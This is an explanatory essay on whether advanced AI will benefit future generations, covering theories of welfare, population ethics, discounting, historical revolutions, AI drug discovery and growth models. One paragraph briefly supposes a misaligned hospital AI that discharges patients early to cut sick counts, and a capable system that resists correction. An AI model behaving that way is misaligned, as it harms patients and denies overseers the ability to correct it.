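# Will Advanced AI Leave Future Generations Better Off?

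## What would count as being better off?

Advanced AI is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do, at least as well and more cheaply. Researchers disagree sharply about what it would mean for people not yet born. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a sufficiently capable system could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He disputes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the arrival of such a system as almost certain doom. Many people are between these positions, cautiously hoping that things can go well if developers and governments handle the risks properly.

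The transition is the period in which developers build advanced AI and it comes into general use, and future generations are the people born after it. Some philosophers think that AI systems could have welfare too, but the term covers only humans. The systems on sale in late 2026 do not clearly meet the definition of advanced AI, though they are improving fast. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4% on AutomationBench. On OpenAI's new set of 99 questions in drug-discovery chemistry, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%, up from 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. All these scores come from the companies selling the models, and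 Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, argue that organisations need to test the models on their own work.

### What makes a life go well

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Wealth is valuable only as a means to welfare, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out, so even if AI makes everybody rich, it doesn't follow that anybody's life will go better. To judge whether it will, we need an account of what welfare consists in. Philosophers' accounts fall into three main families.

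Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures mainly by their duration and intensity, which implies that a barely sentient oyster with one faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who died at eighty. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking some pleasures above others in quality. Robert Nozick's experience machine is harder for hedonists to answer. The machine gives a person whatever experiences she would most value, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing that she is plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, and if he was right, something matters besides how a life feels from the inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, which collects these cases, hedonists can reply that people who chase pleasure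 directly tend to get less of it. Hedonism itself may therefore recommend a habit of valuing real achievement, and our dislike of the machine may be no more than that habit.

Desire theorists say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This explains why the machine is bad for the would-be novelist, who wanted to write a novel and has not written one. But people want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire counts, the addict's life goes very well. Theorists have responded by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. But a monk raised in a monastery since early childhood may want to stay there only because he doesn't know the alternatives, so theorists then proposed counting only the desires a person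 would have if she were fully informed. This version still faces John Rawls's example of a brilliant and well-informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her, while others take the case as a reason to give up the theory.

Those who reject that view usually adopt an objective list theory, which says that things such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy are good for people in themselves. The common complaint is that such lists are elitist, since they imply that a thing can be good for someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. A hybrid view partly meets this complaint by counting an item only when the person enjoys or wants it.

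The three families of theories agree about most changes in living conditions. Curing a painful disease is good according to all of them. They disagree about the more exotic things that advanced AI might bring, such as a life of very convincing entertainment. A hedonist might rate that life highly, while someone whose list of goods includes knowledge and real friends might rate it poorly.

### What the usual measures miss

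Welfare can't be measured directly, so economists and psychologists use proxies. Economists favour consumption, the goods and services a person uses. Pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences and to measure it in money. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists some of what this approach leaves out or captures badly: relationships, a sense of purpose, education, physical and mental health, and the amount and quality of leisure. The standard models also assume that the same bundle of goods benefits everyone equally. Both problems matter a good deal for a technology that could raise consumption while taking away the jobs that give many people their sense of purpose.

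Life expectancy reflects some of the differences in health that consumption misses, but it counts a miserable year the same as a good one. It is also a weaker forecast than its name suggests, because statisticians calculate it from the death rates at each age in a single year. A later medical breakthrough would make the figure too low for babies born that year, and a catastrophe would make it much too high.

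Psychologists mostly ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. This lets people judge for themselves, but their answers reflect contentment, which can differ from welfare on every account except something like hedonism. The monk who knows nothing of the outside world might rate his life highly, and so might a person in the experience machine.

One can also combine several measures. *Beyond GDP?*, by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single figure for each country. This figure generally follows GDP per head (the value of what a country produces, divided by its population) closely, but the two differ widely for some countries. Western Europe is much closer to the United States on this index than in income because, as the American Economic Association explains in a summary of the work, Europeans have more leisure,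 longer lives and less inequality. Oil-rich countries do worse on the index than on GDP per head because their consumption is low and their inequality is high. The index is better than GDP for comparing countries in a given year, but it is less useful for a period of upheaval such as advanced AI would bring. Jones and Klenow (2016) concede in their *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* that it handles transitions poorly, because it assumes a common growth rate and holds leisure and mortality at each age fixed.

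### Better off than whom?

Suppose we had a perfect measure of welfare, and the average is 10 today. In 2100 it would be 15 without advanced AI and 13 with it. If advanced AI is developed, are the people of 2100 better off?

Future generations in this example are three points better off than people today, but two points worse off than people would have been without advanced AI. Whether their lives are decent by a fixed standard depends on where that standard is set. They meet a standard of 8 but not one of 14. All three answers are correct, and many disagreements about AI and the future arise because people use different baselines without saying so.

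Moral philosophy has similar baselines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* distinguishes three ways to understand harm: making someone worse off than she was before, making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and leaving her below a threshold she is entitled to reach. These notions apply to particular people, while the numbers above describe whole generations. This matters because the people alive in 2100 with advanced AI would mostly be different individuals from those alive without it, which leads to a puzzle known as the non-identity problem.

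Comparing descendants with people today is the easiest test to pass. If welfare would have risen anyway, descendants can be better off than people today even though the technology left them worse off than they would have been without it, as in the example. A fixed standard, however, ignores losses among people who stay above it. A thief who takes a rich man's second car has harmed him even if he remains very comfortable, and by the same reasoning a fall from 15 to 13 is a real loss although both figures are above a standard of 8. Some philosophers therefore accept either of two signs of harm, being worse off than one would have been or being below the standard.

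The right way to judge what AI itself does is to compare the world with AI to a world without it. Nobody will ever observe that second world, so the 15 is a guess. It may not be today's world carried safely forward, either. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day as things stand, and he expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow. Another alternative is a world where advanced AI arrives twenty years later, after more work on safety. That might give an average of 16 in 2100, in which case never building AI would also have been a mistake, though a smaller one than building it early.

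### Averages, totals and shares

So far the example has used averages, which don't reflect the number of people. Suppose the world with advanced AI has 12 billion people with an average welfare of 13, and the world without it has 10 billion with an average of 15. Average welfare is higher without AI, but total welfare is higher with it, at 156 billion versus 150 billion. Whether adding people with good lives makes the world better is one of the oldest disputes in population ethics, and anyone who makes a claim about "humanity's welfare" in 2100 takes a side in it, even if unknowingly.

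Economists who study long-term policy usually start from a formula that adds everything up. In Greaves's notation the value of a future is

V = ∫ Δ(t) · Σ w(i, t) dt

where w(i, t) is the welfare of person i at time t, the sum runs over everyone alive at that time, Δ(t) is the weight that welfare at that time receives, and the integral adds up the results over time. To make this usable, economists put consumption in the place of welfare and then suppose that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount. What remains is

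V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

with N(t) people, each consuming c(t) and getting u(c(t)) of welfare from it. The formula takes the size of the population as given. Anyone who uses it to compare populations of different sizes has, as Greaves notes, signed up to the view that the total is what counts.

Greaves calls the last of these simplifications "by any standards far from innocuous", and the average of 13 illustrates why. If half the people of 2100 live at 25 and the other half at 1, perhaps because a few own the machines and the rest have nothing to sell, the average is still 13. But many people think that a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Prioritarians therefore transform each person's welfare before adding it up, so that each further unit counts for less. If the transformation is the square root, the people of 2100 score 5 and 1, an average of 3, while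 a world in which everyone has today's 10 scores about 3.16. On that rule the descendants are worse off than people today, even though their average welfare is higher. A different transformation would change the margin and might change the verdict. Egalitarians go further and hold that no sum over separate lives can be right, because the gap between people matters in itself.

### Whose welfare counts, and when

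Adding two billion people raises the total, but one can fairly ask whom that benefits. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On the strong version, we compare how each person fares with how that same person would otherwise have fared. On the weak version, all that matters is whether anyone who does or will exist gets less than she is owed. Many versions count only people who already exist. Bostrom uses "person-affecting" in this narrow sense, which gives no weight to benefits for someone born in 2090.

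On an impersonal view, the value of an outcome depends on how much welfare it contains, whoever the people turn out to be. People who exist only because of a particular choice count the same as everyone else. Many philosophers believe that any plausible ethics for the long term must be at least partly impersonal.

Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. In the formula, it appears as a Δ(t) that shrinks with time. It differs from the ordinary reasons for discounting, such as the expectation that later people will be richer and need an extra dollar less. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts on the subject. The most common answer for the rate was zero, but the median was 0.5% a year and the mean 1.1%, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount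 the future by?* (2018). At 0.5% a year, welfare a century from now counts about 61% as much as welfare today, and at 1.1%, about a third as much.

### When the outcome is uncertain

The averages of 13 and 15 were also treated as certain. In practice, there is a range of possible outcomes, and with advanced AI some of them are very bad. One source of danger is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For instance, a hospital system told to reduce the number of sick patients might learn to discharge them early. That error is bad but correctable, and the larger fear is of a very capable system that resists correction.

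An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. Misaligned AI could cause one, and so could people who use obedient AI systems to make new biological weapons.

If advanced AI had a 90% chance of doubling welfare from 10 to 20 and a 10% chance of causing extinction, scored as zero, descendants would probably be better off. The expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, would be 18, also better than staying at 10. The gamble could still be a bad one. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying at once. Economists model such caution by having each additional year add less value than the one before. With the degree of caution Bostrom takes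 from health economics, doubling a remaining lifespan makes it worth about 1.67 times as much. The coin toss would need a factor above 2 to be justified, but 1.67 is enough to justify the gamble at 90%, and only a much more cautious person would refuse it. It is also far from obvious that a rule fitted to individual choices about health should apply to a gamble with the whole species.

The stronger reason for doubt is that people rarely have to choose between taking the gamble now and staying at 10 forever. If twenty more years of safety work cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, the expected value after the delay would be 19.6. On an impersonal view with no pure time preference, waiting gives up twenty years of the gain, but the added safety protects everyone who would live afterwards. Someone who is eighty today, and who counts only people already alive, would judge the same delay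 very differently, because they would probably die before it ended.

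## Did earlier technological revolutions leave descendants better off?

The most common argument for expecting advanced AI to benefit people born later is that earlier technologies did. Few people today would trade places with a farm labourer of 1800, who had no antibiotics and a fair chance of losing several children. Only two earlier changes seem large enough to compare with the transition to advanced AI: the shift from foraging to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago, and the industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Distant descendants gained a great deal from both, but the people who lived through them, and their children and grandchildren, often gained little. Some of the first farmers were probably worse off than the foragers before them.

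### The turn to farming

Nobody recorded how the first farmers felt about their lives, so archaeologists study their skeletons. Adult height depends partly on genes and partly on childhood nutrition and illness, so a fall in average height suggests harder childhoods. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, though in some regions height held steady or rose.

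The losses could last thousands of years. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe. Men's average height fell from 171.2 cm among the last foragers to 163.4 cm among the early farmers, and women's fell from 157.5 to 152.0 cm. Women had regained the foragers' height by about AD 850, some 6,000 years later, but men were still 4.5 cm shorter than the male foragers. The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, because these foragers lived on a stretch of the Danube with plenty of fish and were unusually large for Europeans of their time.

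A broader survey, *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), compared 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in most of them people began getting smaller before they farmed. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over millennia while still hunting and gathering, height was broadly stable after farming arrived. In South Asia it fell throughout. Height recovered most clearly in central and northern Europe, a recovery that Stock and colleagues tentatively link to milk drinking and the spread of genes that let adults digest milk.

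Some of the fall in height in Europe may also reflect migration, since the farmers who moved in could have been genetically shorter. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that genetically predicted height also dropped when farming reached Europe. To separate genetics from other causes, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Relative to foragers, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than their genes predicted. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the probability rose to 12%, which most researchers would not accept as firm evidence. Some uncertainty is expected because only 23 of the 167 people lived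 before farming.

Teeth add some support, because hunger or illness in childhood can leave visible defects in the enamel. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites a study in which the frequency of these defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began. Another study found a rate of about 40% in Nubia by 1720–1550 BC. The likely causes, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, were a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and infections that spread in settled villages. It is less clear how much diseases from livestock contributed. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* reports that they appear in ancient human DNA only from about 6,500 years ago, which is too late to explain why the first farmers of central Europe were small. But sheep were infected 1,500 years earlier, so earlier human cases may have left no trace.

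Shorter people are not necessarily sicker, however. Early farmers around the Mediterranean had more children at shorter intervals, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have diverted energy from growth to reproduction. If so, farming may have lowered average welfare in its early centuries while raising total welfare.

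### The pause in British wages

The industrial revolution made people better off much sooner, but not immediately. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% from 1780 to 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

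| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New technology was of little use without mills to house it and towns to house the workers, and in his model it was hard to substitute labour for capital. The return on capital therefore rose from about 10% to over 20%, and profits took a growing share of income. Workers on average saved nothing, so nearly all investment came from the owners of capital and land. He estimates it as

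I/Y = 0.196 × (profits' share of income) + 0.138 × (rents' share of income)

where I is investment and Y is national income. When profits went from 20% to 40% of income, investment therefore rose by almost 4% of national income, other things equal. By the middle of the century it had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow with output. If this is right, the workers of 1820 in effect paid for the comforts of their grandchildren. The model gets the timing of the pause right although Allen fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, which counts in its favour. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen doesn't need these factors to reproduce the pause, but that hardly proves that expensive bread did no harm.

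The figures are disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose by 39% from 1780 to 1840, not 46%, and notes that wages rose by 18% when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. Two other estimates of wage growth are far higher, at 35% and 46.5%. If the highest is right, wages grew faster than output per worker and there was no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds that estimate convincing.

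Crafts objects mainly to the idea that capitalists took the workers' share. The price of British goods such as cotton cloth fell faster than the cost of living, so employers' wage bills could keep pace with the value of their output even while workers could buy little more. Using the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landlords. But he agrees that wages adjusted for the cost of living lagged, and that is the right measure of workers' welfare.

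British workers in 1820 were only slightly better off than their grandparents, but possibly much better off than they would have been without the new technology. Britain's population grew so quickly between 1770 and 1820 that, based on earlier centuries, Crafts would have expected real wages to fall by about 25%. Instead, they rose by about 12%. The comparison with a Britain without the new technology is less certain, because industry itself may have encouraged some of the population growth.

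Neither wage series measures everything that mattered. Life expectancy in England stayed at around 40 from the 1820s to about 1870 and was lower in the worst factory towns. British averages also leave out the enslaved Americans who picked much of the cotton.

### The gains since 1870

After about 1870 the gains become hard to dispute. Average world income, adjusted for prices, is now roughly ten times what it was then, and global life expectancy has risen from about 30 to over 70. Much of Asia and Africa saw most of the improvement only after 1945. The estimates for 1870 are rough, especially outside Europe, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend.

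Much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in childhood. Until around 1850, at least a quarter of all children died before their first birthday and about another quarter died before they turned 15, according to *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, and infections caused more than half of these deaths. Today about one child in 25 dies before 15. This decline benefits parents as well as the children who survive.

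It is harder to say how much of this came from the machines. Allen's model explains the recovery of wages through technology and investment, with no role for unions or the vote, and the order of events supports this. Real wages were growing well before most working men in British towns could vote (1867), before unions had full legal status (1871) and before school was compulsory (1880). These reforms can't have started the rise, though they may have helped to sustain and spread it. Cheap American grain also raised living standards after 1870.

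More children survived because of clean water, sewers, vaccines and eventually antibiotics. Steam engines did not cure disease, and the crowded towns that grew up around them spread it. Sewers and vaccines are technologies too, but poor families could not build their own sewers, so governments had to tax the rich and overrule landlords. They did so partly because voters demanded it and partly because an industrial state needed healthy soldiers and workers who could read.

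### Why the next revolution may be different

Long-run trends are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. If the industrial revolution had carried a 30% chance of killing everyone, the survivors would still see two centuries of progress. Some philosophers think survival is still evidence that the risk was low. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Survival may therefore show that ploughs and looms were safe, but nobody seriously doubted that. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for advanced AI, and humanity has lived with them for only about eighty years. If they carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving that long would still be about 45%.

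Earlier machines also left plenty of work for people. In Allen's account, investment eventually raised wages because new capital needed workers. With advanced AI, investors might put their money into machines that need hardly any workers. The effect on wages would depend partly on who owns the machines. Horses are a useful warning because economic growth brought them more work for most of the nineteenth century, and then engines took nearly all of it within about fifty years. People have an advantage over horses because they can vote and own property, but some of their bargaining power behind nineteenth-century reforms came from the need for their labor.

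The speed of the change may matter as much as its direction. People's height was most stable where they took up farming over millennia. In Britain, James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts dates the steam age proper to after 1830, so people had two generations to adjust. Advanced AI could spread much faster. A quick transition might shorten any new pause, since investment could catch up with the technology sooner. But parliaments and schools can't easily speed up, and people would have less time to notice a mistake before it became permanent.

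Optimists can fairly reply that people made similar predictions about earlier machines. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo expected population growth to force wages back down to subsistence, and Karl Marx thought labour-saving machines would hold them there. All three were wrong, and Engels published his book at about the time wages started to rise. Anyone who now predicts permanent losses for workers should therefore be less confident. But the earlier predictions failed because families began to have fewer children, and because machines made workers more productive and created new jobs for them. Advanced AI might change the effect of machines on workers, and having fewer children would not protect workers if AI could do the new jobs too. Optimists therefore need to explain what people will still be needed for, or how they will prosper if they aren't needed.

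The British case may not be a test of that problem. Crafts tells economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology badly damaging labour's share of income to "look elsewhere". If he is right, pessimists lose a precedent they often cite, but Britain's later prosperity also can't show that a society recovers from such a shock, as optimists would like.

Two revolutions are a very small sample, but they give good reason to think that more knowledge and output improve lives in the long run, so long as humanity survives and ordinary people can claim a share. That is a serious argument for cautious hope, though it provides little evidence about whether those conditions will hold this time. There is much less reason for hope about the children and grandchildren of people alive today, because their counterparts in the 1820s had barely seen wages rise, and the height of European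 farmers took thousands of years to recover.

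## How could advanced AI improve the lives of people born later?

Much of the improvement in people's lives since 1870 came from things people learned, such as how germs spread and how to make fertiliser. The hopeful case for advanced AI is that it could speed up research, that faster research should bring better medicine and more output, and that these should in turn make people's lives go better. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold.

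Dario Amodei made this case early and in detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in making it, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei bases his predictions on what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In the five to ten years after that, he expects biology and medicine to advance as far as they otherwise would in 50 to 100 years. He thinks doctors could by then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and prevent Alzheimer's. He also thinks that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and that the human lifespan could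 double to about 150 years. He thinks perhaps half of these health benefits would reach even the poorest countries in the same period. He also describes poor countries' economies growing by 20% a year, but he calls this a dream scenario that would take a great deal of deliberate effort.

Amodei expects AI to speed up biology greatly because he thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that these discoveries are held up mostly by a lack of people clever enough to make them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Millions of brilliant AI systems might have realised this sooner. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the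 results of earlier ones.

Some of Amodei's numbers are hard to reconcile. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He calls a lifespan of 150 "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. Reaching 150 would require drugs that slow ageing. Amodei accepts this and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, though many drugs that work in rodents fail in people.

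The economic scenario is at least internally consistent. Growth of 20% a year would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's level today, if the population stayed the same size. The fastest-growing East Asian economies grew at about half that rate. Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine, since clever plans do not remove corruption or weak institutions.

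### What drug trials have found so far

Nobody can yet say whether these predictions are right, because their timelines begin only once powerful AI exists, and today's systems do not clearly qualify. But drug companies have used weaker AI for years, and their results are an early test of whether faster research leads to better medicine.

The best result so far comes from rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that Insilico got from target to candidate drug in 18 months, instead of the usual three or four years, and that patients' lung function improved more at higher doses in a trial. That trial had only 71 patients. A trial with 320 should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found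 Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

Results across the industry are mixed. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the industry average. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 40% passed, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from AI-focused companies advanced from phase 2, against 29% for the whole industry. The phase 2 rates for AI drugs are similar in the two sources, which differ mostly in the rates they give for ordinary drugs. Both rely on small samples, and Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

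Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The agency should decide on zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, in early 2027. Even an approval might not settle whether AI can discover drugs that reach patients, because people dispute whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Nimbus, the company that found it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the industry has no agreed standard for how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as AI-discovered.

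Better molecules may not help much if testing remains slow. Drug development can take 15 years, so saving two years at the start would still leave 13. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a rate that has barely changed in decades. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. He has a point, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But a trial of a drug meant to extend life by thirty years would still take decades, unless researchers find a reliable early sign that ageing has slowed.

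AI might also predict trial results. KSL describes a company, BioinvestGPT, that forecast six high-profile trials and has been right about five. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

### Why output may grow slowly

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that steps like these trials, which he calls weak links, will slow the gains from AI throughout the economy. Someone with a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

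How much weak links matter depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and write it as σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a large set of tasks. Leaving out their terms for the importance of each task and for general productivity, output is

Y = [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di ]^(σ/(σ−1))

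where y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done and i runs from 0 to 1. If σ is one half, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / ∫ (1/y(i)) di

Suppose that y(i) is 1 for every task, so that Y is also 1. AI now makes a share s of the tasks costless, and the economy can do unlimited amounts of them. For those tasks 1/y(i) falls to zero, while the rest still contribute 1 − s in total. So

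Y = 1/(1 − s)

Making half of all tasks costless doubles output, and making nine tenths costless raises it tenfold. Similarly, if a traveller could cover half the distance instantly, the trip would take half as long, and no further improvement to that half could save more time.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that everyone who used to do the automated tasks is left idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be squared. The second is the elasticity. If it is lower, the gain is much smaller.

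| Share of tasks made costless | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.5, freed workers move | Output, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 3.16 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would add little. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports the essay's calculation that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives that figure.

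Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation spreads gradually through both production and research. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060. The usual American growth rate of 2% a year would by itself almost double incomes by 2060. In the simulations that Jones presented in February 2026, income per person reaches nearly two and a half times its old trend level by about 2100. Jones and Tonetti call the work very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in the past.

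### The case for much faster growth

Optimists about growth put most weight on research. Everybody can use a new idea at once, so ideas raise living standards everywhere, and until recently only people could look for them. Companies could copy a machine researcher as often as they could pay for the chips. In a simple model, let A be the stock of ideas, R the number of researchers, and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find:

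growth rate of A = R / A^β

If the researchers are people, steady growth needs ever more people. Suppose instead that they are machines, that society spends a fixed share of its income on them, and that income rises in proportion to A. Then R also rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Growth accelerates without limit if β is below 1, because each idea speeds up the search for the next, and fades if β is above 1. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is about 3 for the American economy, which would seem to rule out an explosion under these assumptions. Growth could still explode with a β of 3 if machines could build more machines, because R would then grow much faster than A. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, Tom Davidson, and the research group Epoch AI have explored ways this could happen.

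Jones and Tonetti include this feedback and still find a slow start. In one scenario, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time, which means the model stops applying at some point. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at them. The two paths look almost the same for the first 75 years.

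Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, because general-purpose robots would let the tasks people still do improve as fast as the machines. The post also reasonably objects that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But some weak links aren't human labour. Robots can't make more land or finish a 52-week drug trial sooner.

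Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, far less than any of these estimates. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that he relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy from small improvements is the affected tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu puts the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, which gives a total gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. He expects even smaller gains from tasks that depend on context and have results that are hard to check. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his choice of data and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year.

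The forecasts differ mostly because they cover different scenarios. Acemoglu considers AI that does a small share of tasks and has no effect on the pace of discovery. Writers who predict explosive growth assume that machines take over nearly all tasks, including research and physical work. Jones and Tonetti also allow for that, but over generations, and they assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore of little use for predicting the effects of advanced AI. Still, explosive growth by 2040 would require robots and AI to spread through the economy in less than fifteen years, whereas electricity and computers each took about fifty.

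AI could also make people better off even if economic growth doesn't speed up. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and the rate didn't rise with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics or the internet. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggests that each of these inventions may have kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find. If AI does the same, its benefit will be hard to notice, because growth will continue at its usual rate instead of slowing.

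### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not risen since the 1940s even though incomes had grown a great deal. He suggested that people judge their income against what others have. If that fully explains the pattern, a technology that raises everyone's income would not make people happier.

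Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked at many more countries in 2008 and disagreed. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, and a given difference in income went with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as within them. This would be surprising if only relative income mattered. They found no income at which the benefit stopped. Each additional dollar added less satisfaction, but doubling income added about the same amount at any level. Easterlin replied that over periods of ten years or more, countries with faster economic growth do not become happier faster. The United States fits his view, but Stevenson and Wolfers found rising satisfaction in Japan and much of Europe after accounting for changes in the survey questions.

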